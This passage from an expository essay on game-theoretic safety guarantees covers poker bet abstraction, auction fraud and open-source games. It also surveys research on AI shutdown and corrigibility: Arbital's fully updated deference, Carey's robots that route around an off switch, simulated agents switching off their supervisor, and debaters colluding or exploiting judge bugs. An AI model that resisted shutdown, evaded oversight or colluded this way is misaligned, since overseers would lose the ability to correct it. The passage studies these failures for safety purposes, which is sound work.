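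Giving the human better information can also reduce deference. In a version with three operating systems, the assistant always waits for the human if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best strategy has the assistant run one type of code without waiting, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. These examples show that deference and payoff can conflict, but not how often they do. All of the games last one round and have no penalty for asking the human.

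### Whether deference lasts

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers several goals possible and believes that humans know which is right. At first it has five options. It can pursue one of three goals, aim for a compromise, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. Suppose two goals remain plausible, a compromise would score 4 on either, and the humans would score 7 on the right one. The AI could score 10 by pursuing the right goal, but it doesn't know which one that is, so shutting down is its best option.

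Arbital then adds a sixth option: avoid shutdown, learn as much as possible about what the humans want, and then pursue that goal. In the example, an AI that can identify the right goal this way scores 10, so it no longer prefers to shut down. Even if it hasn't learned anything yet, it has a reason to resist shutdown now if it can foresee that it will learn enough later.

This is the email example with the error rate close to zero, where the human ended up better off. An AI that has correctly learned what people want does them no harm by acting on it. Deferring to the human can also hurt her when her decisions are poor. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues, who showed that an agent that infers a fallible human's real preferences can serve her better than one that obeys her literal orders.

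The disagreement is mostly about whether the AI will have learned the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents Arbital's argument as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its comic example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask people many questions, but no answer could make it give up on paperclips. The AI's list of possible goals omits the right one, just as a designer's list of actions can omit a window.

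Supporters of uncertain objectives can answer that designers should give the AI a broader range of possible goals, and that an AI with much left to learn might defer for a long time. Both points seem reasonable, but deference is still most reliable while the AI is uncertain and has no better way to learn than asking. It is least reliable when the AI is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

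*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case of this kind. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. Half of the faulty robots face a situation where the error matters, and they cause an outcome worth −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average, while no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative value. Giving the human an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

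If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the switch works and the human can secure an average of 0.9. But Carey adds one more action, a route that avoids the only place where the switch works. A faulty robot takes that route, and the loss of 2.5 returns.

One remedy is to reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot without a fault shuts down, and the human gains nothing. A more careful scheme, called utility indifference, makes the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot expects to earn by carrying on. The robot then has no reason to avoid the switch or to keep it. It stays within reach of the switch if the detour earns slightly less than the direct route, but takes the detour if that earns slightly more, perhaps because the robot can put the switch's parts to another use. In the equilibrium test, the two sides are equal,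 so any added action that earns slightly more breaks the equilibrium.

Learned agents can show the same dependence on small differences in payoff. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) trains a simulated "child" to care for a "mother" who can interrupt it, then considers an extra action that switches her off. The paper calculates that the child leaves her alone only if the reward for care is at least 0.8165 times the child's own reward. If its own reward is 6, the reward for care must be at least about 4.9. When the child's own reward was 6, agents from all five training runs frequently switched the mother off in the versions where she stops the child, but almost never in the versions where she corrects it. The threshold applies only to this small simulated world, and the paper states that its method doesn't protect the supervisor.

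An action can also be missing from the robot's own model. Carey describes a robot that treats a good human action and a bad one as the same. It watches the human choose the good one every time and predicts her behaviour perfectly, so it passes a test meant to detect faulty models. When it starts acting alone, it does the bad one. If the good action is "shut down", the robot can ignore that instruction forever. Carey wants a small, verified module that can shut a system down even when its reward function, its beliefs or its set of available actions are wrong. The module would enforce shutdown instead of relying on the robot's incentive to comply.

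### Debate

Debate is a proposed way to train AI models on questions whose answers people can't easily check. Two models argue about an answer, a judge decides who wins, and the winner gets the reward. The judge is weaker than the models and usually checks only a small part of the argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which answering honestly is the equilibrium strategy for both sides. It also proposes training that moves the models towards that equilibrium.

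A proof about debate can't depend on a list of arguments, because nobody could write one. It has roughly this form instead:

$$u(h, \sigma) \ge v \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ with } \mathrm{cost}(\sigma) \le T,$$

where *h* is the honest strategy, σ is the opponent's strategy, and *T* limits how much computation the opponent can use. An argument that no human has ever thought of is covered if the opponent can produce it within the limit. Adding actions to the model isn't necessary, because the proof already includes them.

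Earlier debate protocols had trouble with obfuscated arguments. Suppose a model argues that a harmful change to some software is safe by breaking the claim into 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is false. Its honest opponent may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to find the false step, because finding it might take far more computation than building the argument did. Under these protocols, a debater who couldn't point to a flaw lost, so a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw.

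In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. In the software example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9% without having to find the false one. If we treat the claims as independent, the probability that all are true is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%.

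The example also shows why the protocol needs a stability requirement. If the estimator had given 99.99% instead, the result would have been about 90%, and the verdict would have changed because of a difference too small for anyone to check reliably. With only three claims, the same difference moves the result from 99.7% to 99.97%, which hardly matters. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

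The paper proves that an honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator if the prover has a stable argument made of claims that the estimator can assess. It also proves that an honest estimator, using about as much computation as the prover, can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The second result improves on the earlier protocols, which required the honest side to have a large advantage in computing power. Because the protocol can't tell a true conclusion that has only unstable arguments from a false one, it rejects some true claims, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

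These guarantees cover arguments, but a model in a debate may also be able to exploit a bug in the program that records the judge's decisions, or contact its opponent and agree to take turns winning. Giving the honest side unlimited computation wouldn't help against either, because neither is a step in an argument. After the Hugging Face incident, a debate's designers would have good reason to enforce the separation as well as assume it.

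The pattern of the judge's mistakes also matters. If the judge gets a random 1% of questions wrong, the errors should affect about 1% of decisions. If the judge always gets the same 1% wrong, a dishonest debater may be able to steer every debate towards one of those questions, since the debaters choose which small claims the argument depends on. The seller models that accepted invented treaties had this kind of systematic error. Limiting computation doesn't protect against it, because producing an argument that exploits a known weakness can take very little computation.

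The proofs also describe good strategies without showing that training will find them. The safety case sketch requires a protocol in which models with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium during training. A debate in which neither model's strategy is changing might still be far from equilibrium, as the hide-and-seek agents were before they learned box surfing.

### Impossibility results

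A new action might break a proof that a system is safe or a proof that it can't be, depending on who gains the action. A guarantee usually means that some design works against every action the opponent can take, so a new opponent action could break it. An impossibility result means that every design fails in some situation. New opponent actions only add ways to fail, so they don't threaten this result, but a new option for the designer could break it by working.

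The main theorem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* fits this pattern. It concerns an AI adviser whose advice both a defender and an attacker can read. The attacker can solve any problem the defender can, plus any problem about as hard as computing a determinant, but nothing harder. Under these conditions, the AI can't have all of these properties:

- In every game, its advice lets the defender compute her best worst-case strategy.
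- In at least one game, its advice does not let the attacker compute his.
- It gives the same advice to everyone because it doesn't know who is asking.

The reason is that knowing one side's best strategy completes most of the work of finding the other's. Solving a large zero-sum game from scratch can take a long series of steps that nobody knows how to do in parallel. But an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy only has to solve a set of linear equations. In the shop, if the AI advises the guard to toss a coin, the thief can solve for the probability *q* of trying the front door that makes both doors equally good for the guard. That requires q − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q, so *q* is ½.

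The theorem covers all "generic" zero-sum games, meaning those without certain exact ties. The shop with a window isn't generic, because a thief who always uses the window leaves the guard with two equally good replies. But tiny random changes to the payoffs remove such ties with probability one, so adding a move for the guard or the thief produces either another generic game or one very close to a generic game. The theorem therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that real attackers have more options than the model includes.

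The paper also discusses several new options for the AI or its designers, which don't contradict the theorem because they change a property it assumes. Designers could screen users before giving them access, or encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it. The AI could ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer, although an attacker might learn to imitate a defender. It could also give deliberately imperfect advice, which would make it somewhat less useful to honest users.

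Small changes of this kind can make a large difference. In one of the paper's games, each player gets ½ on average if the AI says nothing or reveals everything it knows. If it reveals only the facts that help the defender and withholds those that help the attacker, the defender's average rises to ¾, even though both players can read everything it says. The main theorem doesn't apply to this game, which concerns missing information rather than limited computing power.

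Two results about shutdown also avoid relying on a complete list of moves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments with one action that switches the agent off and another that replaces its reward with a permanent one more than twice as large as any it could normally receive. It proves that no single reward function makes an agent accept correction in the full sense across all such environments. An environment with further actions still contains these two, so the theorem still covers it. Here too, the designer can avoid the result by building the agent differently, and the paper then studies agents with several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first.

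*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) instead states conditions on the agent. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. To avoid this behavior, a designer would have to build an agent that violates at least one of the conditions, and Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to finding a condition to violate.

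Impossibility results are more likely than guarantees to hold when the opponent gains new actions, but they establish less. The adviser theorem shows that an AI that is fully helpful in every game cannot withhold the attacker's best strategy in even one. It does not quantify how much harm a slightly less helpful AI could prevent, and the paper acknowledges that its computational model makes this tradeoff hard to measure.

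## Poker as a measured case

For most of the unlisted actions described so far, nobody could calculate how much the designer lost, because nobody had a complete model of the game. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker is an exception. Its full rules are public and its payoffs are in chips, but it is too large to solve exactly, so researchers solved smaller versions with a short list of bet sizes. They then let the resulting programs play opponents who could bet any amount, which let them measure how many chips the programs lost because of the missing bets.

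### A short list of bets

Each hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind from one player and half as much from the other. The players receive two private cards each, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If neither player folds, the better five-card hand wins.

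In limit poker the size of every raise is fixed, so a player never has more than three actions. In no-limit poker a player can bet any number of their remaining chips, so they often have thousands of actions. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) puts limit poker at about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points and the competition version of no-limit at more than 10<sup>160</sup>. A program called Cepheus essentially solved the limit game in 2015, using over 900 years of processor time, but the same approach could not work for no-limit.

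Designers shrink the game with *action abstraction*, which keeps only a few of the real actions. A typical list is fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all-in (bet everything). *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) points out that a player with $20,000 probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 one. Most programs also use card abstraction, which treats similar hands as identical. The program then finds an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game, and its worst-case guarantee covers only opponents who keep to the listed bets.

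### Treating an unlisted bet as a listed one

When an opponent bets an unlisted amount, the program needs a reply from a strategy that doesn't mention it. The traditional answer is *action translation*, which treats the bet as one of the nearest listed sizes. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, describes the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which chooses between them at random. If the bet is *x* and the nearest listed sizes are *A* and *B*, all measured in pots, the program treats *x* as *A* with probability

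$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as *B* otherwise. Suppose the list includes bets of one pot and two pots, and the opponent bets 1.5. Then *f* is (0.5 × 2)/(1 × 2.5) = 0.4, so the program treats the bet as one pot 40% of the time and as two pots 60% of the time.

The formula comes from exact solutions of simplified poker games, and a small example shows why it makes sense. Suppose the opponent makes the last bet of a hand, holding either a certain winner or nothing. A bluff of *s* pots wins one pot if the program folds and loses *s* pots if it calls, so bluffing makes zero profit on average if the program calls with probability 1/(1 + *s*). The program should therefore call a one-pot bet half the time, a two-pot bet a third of the time and a 1.5-pot bet 40% of the time. The mapping also gives 40% for the 1.5-pot bet, because it treats the bet as one pot with probability 0.4 and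 as two pots with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.4. A program that always treated 1.5 pots as two would call only a third of the time, and each bluff would earn the opponent a sixth of a pot on average.

If more betting follows, though, the program also has the wrong pot size. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the program calls a bet of 150. The pot is now 400, but the program's strategy assumes either 300 or 500. Later bets can increase the error.

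Ganzfried helped build Claudico, which played 80,000 hands against four top professionals in 2015. In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had translated a raise to a smaller size, so it was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. A player with 10,000 already in must add another 10,000 to call an all-in bet for a pot of 40,000, and needs a 25% chance of winning to break even. A player with 7,000 in must add 13,000 and needs a 32.5% chance. Claudico's hand had about a 33% chance of winning against its opponent's pair of nines.

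In another hand, a player raised by slightly less than Claudico's smallest listed raise. The mapping treated this as a call, which had about a 3% chance of happening. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting about three quarters of its chips in the pot. Ganzfried and Doug Polk, one of the professionals, reviewed the logs and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed.

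Claudico lost the match by about 0.092 big blinds per hand, a loss that was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Polk seemed to regard the misread bets as Claudico's biggest weakness. Such errors were individually rare, but Ganzfried notes that they can add up against opponents who try to cause them.

Better translation wouldn't have removed the problem, because a list of bets short enough for the game to be solved must leave gaps. Some programs made corrective bets to bring the real pot back towards the assumed one, but these were bets they would otherwise have avoided. Claudico had a better remedy on the last betting round, where it re-solved the rest of the hand using the true pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play.

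### What the missing bets cost

Calculating exploitability exactly for full no-limit poker was impractical, so Lisý and Bowling built a simple opponent, called local best response, whose winnings give a lower bound. They gave it access to the program's strategy, which a human player wouldn't have. After each of the program's moves, it works out how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of cards. It then compares the available bets, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. For a bet of *a* chips into a pot of *P*, when it has nothing to call, the estimated profit is

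$$F P + (1-F)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)a\big],$$

where *F* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the opponent's chance of winning if it doesn't. For example, betting 200 into a pot of 100 is worth 60 − 20 = 40 chips if *F* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.3. The opponent makes the most profitable bet, or calls or folds if that is better. Because it looks only one move ahead, a stronger opponent could win more.

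Lisý and Bowling tested it on a program with no card abstraction and only four actions in its list: fold, call, bet the pot and all-in. This separated the effect of missing bets from that of grouping cards. Each player started with 100 big blinds. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

| Opponent | Bets the opponent could use | Program's loss |
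|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | Listed bets only | 90 |
| Local best response | Listed bets only | −536 ± 87 (a win) |
| Local best response | 56 sizes | 2,403 ± 87 |
| Local best response, against softer translation | 56 sizes | 1,981 ± 224 |
| Local best response | Minimum, 2, 4 and 8 pots, all-in | 1,849 |

When play was limited to the program's own list of actions, the program was close to an equilibrium, since even a perfect opponent could win only 90. The simple opponent lost 536 under that limit, but won 2,403 once it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

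A player who folds every hand loses one big blind half the time and half a big blind otherwise, or 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. The program's strategy, which took a huge computation to produce, therefore lost more than three times as much as folding every hand. "Softer" translation, which mixes the replies to neighbouring listed sizes instead of always using the nearest one, helped somewhat, but the program still lost over two and a half times as much as by folding. A handful of extra bets caused most of the losses, so a designer could not fix the problem by finding one odd size among the 56.

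The figure of 90 is exact and remains correct for the small game. The other losses are lower bounds on what the best opponent could win. The worst case got worse, as expected when an opponent gains actions, but how much worse depended on what the list had left out. This program's list had no bet sizes between one pot and all-in.

The results were different for programs that had entered the annual computer poker competition. These programs used more detailed lists of bets but grouped the cards. Hyperborean 2013, from the University of Alberta, lost 4,743 to an opponent restricted to the bets on Hyperborean's list and 5,062 to one with 56 bet sizes. The 2014 version lost 4,789 and 4,675, respectively. The opponent can do slightly worse with more choices because its method is short-sighted. Most of the measured loss in these programs came from grouping the cards, and the unlisted bets added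 little or nothing.

Ordinary competition had not revealed either weakness, because the programs had all learned from short lists of actions and rarely exposed one another to actions outside those lists. The top three programs in 2016 finished within 24 of each other in head-to-head matches, while the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested each lost more than 3,180 to the simple opponent.

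### Solving the game again during play

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced translation with a new calculation. If an opponent in an auction bids $101 and the list contains only $100, their program works out a reply to $101. They call the method *nested subgame solving*, and in poker it works as follows:

1. Before play, the program solves a small game with a short list of bets. The result, called the blueprint, includes a strategy and an estimate of what each possible hand is worth to the opponent.
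2. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program builds a new game that starts just after it, with the true pot size.
3. It adds an imaginary choice at the start. With each possible hand, the opponent can enter the new game or take the hand's estimated value and stop.
4. The program solves this game and plays the resulting strategy.
5. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet, it repeats the process from there.

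The third step is needed because poker players can't see each other's cards. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difficulty. Suppose the first player has secretly chosen a move, and the second player's program solves only the rest of the game. If the program assumes that the first player chose each move a third of the time, every reply earns 0 on average, so the program may settle on "always rock". A first player who knows this will choose paper and win every time.

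The imaginary choice prevents this by letting the first player stop and take what their move is worth in equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is 0 for every move. If the program always replied with rock, a first player who had chosen paper would play on and win 1. The program can keep all three moves from being worth more than 0 only by playing each reply a third of the time.

This construction also suits unexpected actions. When a bet is outside the program's model, the program has no figures for how often the opponent would make it with each hand. The imaginary choice makes those figures unnecessary, because the solution has to work whichever hands the opponent brings into the new game.

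### What the proof assumes

Brown and Sandholm prove two kinds of result. The stricter kind requires the new strategy to be no more exploitable than the blueprint. For an unlisted bet, however, the blueprint has no reply of its own, and the only obvious substitute is translation, which is highly exploitable. They therefore relaxed this requirement and used estimated values instead. Their second theorem then gives

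$$\mathrm{exploitability} \;\le\; \mathrm{exploitability}(\sigma^*) + 2\Delta.$$

Here σ\* is the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the parts of the game the program re-solves, and Δ is the largest error in the estimated values. If no estimate is wrong by more than 10 thousandths of a big blind, the new strategy is at most 20 thousandths worse than σ\*.

The theorem applies to two-player, zero-sum games in which each player sees every move the other makes. It also assumes that the rest of the blueprint stays fixed, but new bet sizes can change how a player should act before anyone uses them. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) solves a small poker game exactly and shows that both the bettor's and the caller's equilibrium strategies depend on the permitted range of bets.

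The bound is useful only if the estimates are good. They assume the opponent plays as well as possible using listed bets, so they could be too low if an unlisted bet were much more valuable. Brown and Sandholm found that a few near-optimal bets were generally enough to estimate the values well. An abstraction can give accurate estimates even when its strategy is poor. In one simplified poker game, they solved a version only 0.02% of the full size. An opponent could beat the resulting strategy for one of the two players by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the estimated value of the game was 35 thousandths, close to the true 37.

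### What the experiments found

To measure the repair exactly, Brown and Sandholm used a smaller poker game in which bets could be half the pot, three quarters of it or the whole pot. One player's list left out the three-quarter bet, and neither player grouped the cards. When that player used pseudo-harmonic translation, the opponent could win 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so leaving out one size between two listed ones was enough to cause a large loss. The best version of nested solving reduced the loss by over 90%, to 119, and the other four versions reduced it to about 150 or less.

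One of those other versions had no safety guarantee because it assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint until then. It scored 148 here, but in an experiment on grouped cards, the same kind of method increased exploitability from 41 to 397, while every safe method reduced it.

Brown and Sandholm used nested solving in Libratus, which played 120,000 hands against four top professionals in January 2017. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus re-solved the rest of the hand after every bet its opponent made. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, with high statistical significance. Nested solving also let Libratus avoid grouping cards in those rounds, so better handling of unlisted bets can't explain all of its improvement over Claudico. A win over four people also doesn't establish a limit on exploitability, as the attacks on superhuman Go programs showed.

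DeepStack, another program that beat professionals, re-solves the game repeatedly during each hand. As Schmid describes it, the program carries forward only the probabilities of its own possible hands and a limit on what each of the opponent's hands may be worth. It looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that.

### Learning the list, and learning the rules

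Nested solving still needs a list of bets for later moves in the hand. In *RL-CFR*, Li, Fang and Huang (2024) trained a neural network to choose that list for each situation. The default list had bets of half a pot, one pot and two pots, plus fold, call and all-in. The network could replace the three bet sizes with up to three others, each no larger than five pots.

The program with learned lists beat a similar program with the default list by 64 ± 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also beat one with six fixed sizes by 23, in about two thirds of the running time. On the last betting round, its exploitability was 17, compared with 20 for the default list. These improvements mainly concern which bets a program should consider. In the main comparison, each program had access to the other's strategy, which avoided the problem of unexpected bets. When Li and colleagues tested their program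 against Slumbot, an outside opponent that might make bets outside the game tree, they used nested solving again.

*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) removes a different requirement, that someone program in the rules of the game. Its method, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from recorded play and groups similar situations to keep the model small enough to search. In three large versions of Goofspiel, a card game with hidden bids, LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of games against a strong learned program that couldn't look ahead.

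LAMIR does not handle chance events such as dealing cards properly, so it isn't yet suited to poker. It also doesn't shorten the list of actions, and Kubíček and Lisý expect a game with very many bet sizes to remain difficult. More importantly for unlisted actions, LAMIR learns to predict the available moves from a simulator that supplies complete training games and the legal moves in each situation. If the simulator left out a move that was possible in the real game, nothing in the training would reveal it.

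### Why the repair worked in poker

The rules of poker specify what every bet does, so Libratus could build a correct model of the situation within the game even after a bet it had never seen. A bet of 137 chips, for example, adds 137 chips to the pot, and the other player can then fold, call or raise. A designer often can't build such a model for an agent that runs commands on other people's computers.

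The program also saw each bet immediately, and the game stopped until it replied, so an unlisted bet couldn't take any chips from it before it answered. An agent acting in the world doesn't have to wait for anyone, and its designers may not see what it does, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents used. Better logging would help, but an agent can do harm before anyone reads the log.

Finally, the program could calculate the consequences, because every hand ends with a known number of chips changing owners. There is no comparable formula for how a seller will respond to an invented treaty, or for what an attack on another company will cost. Simulators fall in between. The designers of the hide-and-seek game had the code that made box surfing possible, so they could reproduce its effects, but only after they had seen it happen.

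Even with all this information, the repair works only if a good reply exists. Poker players usually have one, since they can answer an unusual bet with the same three kinds of action as any other bet. The guard in the shop has no good reply to the window, so solving that game again wouldn't help without a new action, such as locking the window.

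## Auctions and other mechanisms with several agents

The guard in the shop has to accept the building as it is, but someone who runs an auction can choose the rules. Economists use this freedom to give participants a reason to be honest. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that takes a report from each participant, such as a bid or a forecast, and determines an outcome and any payments. It is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is each participant's best choice.

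Take a sealed-bid auction for a painting in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. One bidder values the painting at 10. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can't lower the price by bidding 9. If the best rival bid is 9.50, bidding 9 loses her a profit of 0.50. If it is 11, bidding 12 wins her the painting at a loss of 1. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and the proof has this form:

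$$u_i(v_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i, r_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } r_i, r_{-i} \in R.$$

Here v<sub>i</sub> is a bidder's true value, r<sub>i</sub> is any other report she could make, r<sub>−i</sub> is everyone else's reports, and *R* is the set of reports the rules recognise. A bid of 9 belongs to *R*, but entering the auction twice or paying a rival to stay away does not.

### One bidder with two names

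The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends this idea to several items and allows bids on combinations of them. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the other bidders receive.

Ann wants two items together and values the pair at 8, but a single item is worth nothing to her. Ben values each item at 5. If both bid honestly, Ben wins both items and pays 8, because Ann would have received 8 without him. He can do better by registering twice:

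| Ben's bids | Ben pays | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for each item, under one name | 8 | 2 |
| 5 for one item under each of two names | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 |
| 8 for one item under each of two names | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the auction calculates that without Ben's first name, the remaining bidders could receive at most 8, either by giving Ann the pair or by giving the second name its item. With the first name present, the second name still receives 8, so the first appears to impose no loss on anyone and pays nothing. The same is true of the second name.

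The seller loses all the revenue, and the items can also go to a bidder who values them less. If Ben valued each item at only 3, the pair would be worth more to Ann than to him, but the same two bids would still win him both items for free.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, examine fraud by bidders who use false names. They note that the VCG auction is incentive compatible and efficient when nobody does this. That theorem remains true, but if one of two bidders uses a second name, the auction models them as three players. *False-name-Proof Auction Protocols* (2007) gives a similar example, in which a second name reduces a bidder's total payment from $8 to $5.

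Honesty is a dominant strategy only if it does at least as well as the new action against every possible set of rival bids, so Ann's bid of 8 is enough to break the guarantee. False names aren't always profitable, though. If Ann bids 15, Ben's two bids of 8 still win, but each name pays 7, so he spends 14 on items worth 10 to him. Ben no longer has a strategy that is best whatever Ann does, so he has to guess her bid.

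One remedy is to check identities, which would enforce the designer's list of players. But *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information* (Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo) describes identifying every participant in an internet auction as virtually impossible. The alternative is to change the rules so that extra names don't help. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) calls an auction *false-name-proof* if nobody has an incentive to submit several bids under different identities, and identifies a condition, subadditivity, that characterises the allocation rules of such auctions.

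The simplest false-name-proof design sells everything as one bundle at the second-highest bid. A second name can't help Ben, because another bid on the same bundle could only raise his price. But if two separate people each value one item at 7, the bundle goes to Ann, who values it at 8, when splitting it would have produced a total value of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes another design that withstands false names. In the paper's simulations, this design produced more total value than always selling one bundle, but it doesn't guarantee the most efficient allocation.

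Some loss of efficiency is unavoidable. Suppose an auction always gives the items to the people who value them most and makes honest bidding best for anyone who bids under one name. It never charges winners more than they bid, and losers neither pay nor receive anything. Ann bids 8 for a pair of items, and two other people win by bidding 7 for one item each. Either of them would still have won with any bid above 1, since 1 + 7 = 8. Neither can therefore pay more than 1, because otherwise a lower bid would have been better than an honest one.

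If one person who values the two items together at 6 replaces the two winners, an efficient auction should give both items to Ann. But this person can enter under two names, bid 7 under each, and win both items for at most 2. A bidder can therefore gain by using false names in any auction with the properties above.

### Side payments and bribes

A bidder can also pay a rival outside the auction. If the painting is worth 10 to one bidder and 8 to another, the first normally pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. She could instead pay her rival 3 to bid nothing. She then pays nothing in the auction, so her profit rises from 2 to 10 − 3 = 7. Her rival is 3 better off, and the seller receives nothing. The side payment changes what the rival gains by bidding honestly, even though the rules of the auction stay the same.

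Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study how far outside interests can distort a decision. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a severe storm is, decides how much to spend on flood barriers, and later pays the experts according to their accuracy. Some experts may also gain from the spending, for instance through ties to a construction company.

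Suppose the city spends $100 million times the average probability reported by 10 experts, and uses a standard rule that pays each expert $100,000 × (1 − squared error). Overstating the probability by *d* then costs an expert $100,000 × *d*² on average. If one expert also earns a cent for every dollar the city spends, overstating by *d* brings her another $100,000 × *d*. Her best choice is *d* = ½, so she reports 80% when she believes 30%, and the city spends $5 million too much. Raising the total budget for experts from $1 million to $10 million reduces her exaggeration to 5 percentage points and the overspending to $500,000.

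Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no mechanism with a finite budget can remove the distortion completely. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, for some beliefs the decision will be wrong by at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n},$$

where γ limits the experts' combined outside interests, β is the budget, ℓ is how strongly spending responds to the average report, and *n* is the number of experts. They also design a mechanism that comes close to this limit for a family of decision rules, by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports.

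The designer only needs to know how large the experts' outside interests are in total, and doesn't have to list them. The city can reduce the distortion by paying more, responding less to the reports, or consulting more experts. However, consulting more experts on the same budget gives each one less reason to work hard on a forecast, an effect the model leaves out.

A bribe is easier to guard against than an existing interest because the briber has to make a profit. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough budget can eliminate bribes. Roughly, β/*v* has to exceed ℓ²/*n*, where *v* is the briber's gain per dollar of spending. In their example, a company promises an expert a share of whatever the city spends, including money the city would have spent anyway.

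Suppose the honest figure is $30 million and the company earns 10 cents for every dollar spent. If the budget for experts is $1 million, offering one of them a cent per dollar spent raises the spending to $35 million. The company earns an extra $500,000 and pays the expert $350,000. If the budget is $2 million, the same offer raises the spending to only $32.5 million. The company then earns an extra $250,000 but pays $325,000, so the bribe isn't worth making.

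But if the company can see the reports, it might bribe an expert by paying for an exaggerated report instead of promising a share of the spending. With the $2 million budget, exaggerating by 10 points costs an expert $2,000 on average and earns the company $100,000, so a bribe of $3,000 would leave both better off. The budget that was large enough to prevent the bribe in the model is far too small to prevent this one.

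### Programs in place of actions

Players can also change a game by committing in advance. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Normally, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. But suppose each player instead submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Both players earn 3, and a player who switches to any other program earns at most 1. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, although two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

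The same trick could harm other people. For example, two sellers could use it to keep prices high in a single round, without the repeated punishments that the pricing algorithms learned to use.

The equilibrium also assumes that the program a player shows is the one that runs. A player who can show a copy and secretly run a program that defects will earn 5 instead of 3, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium when this action is available.

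Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first asked models which of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for 10 rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the descriptive class names. When they scrambled all the names in the code, its accuracy fell only to 84%.

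Another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over 10 stages. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The programs read each other's code mostly at the first stage and later relied more on the record of play.

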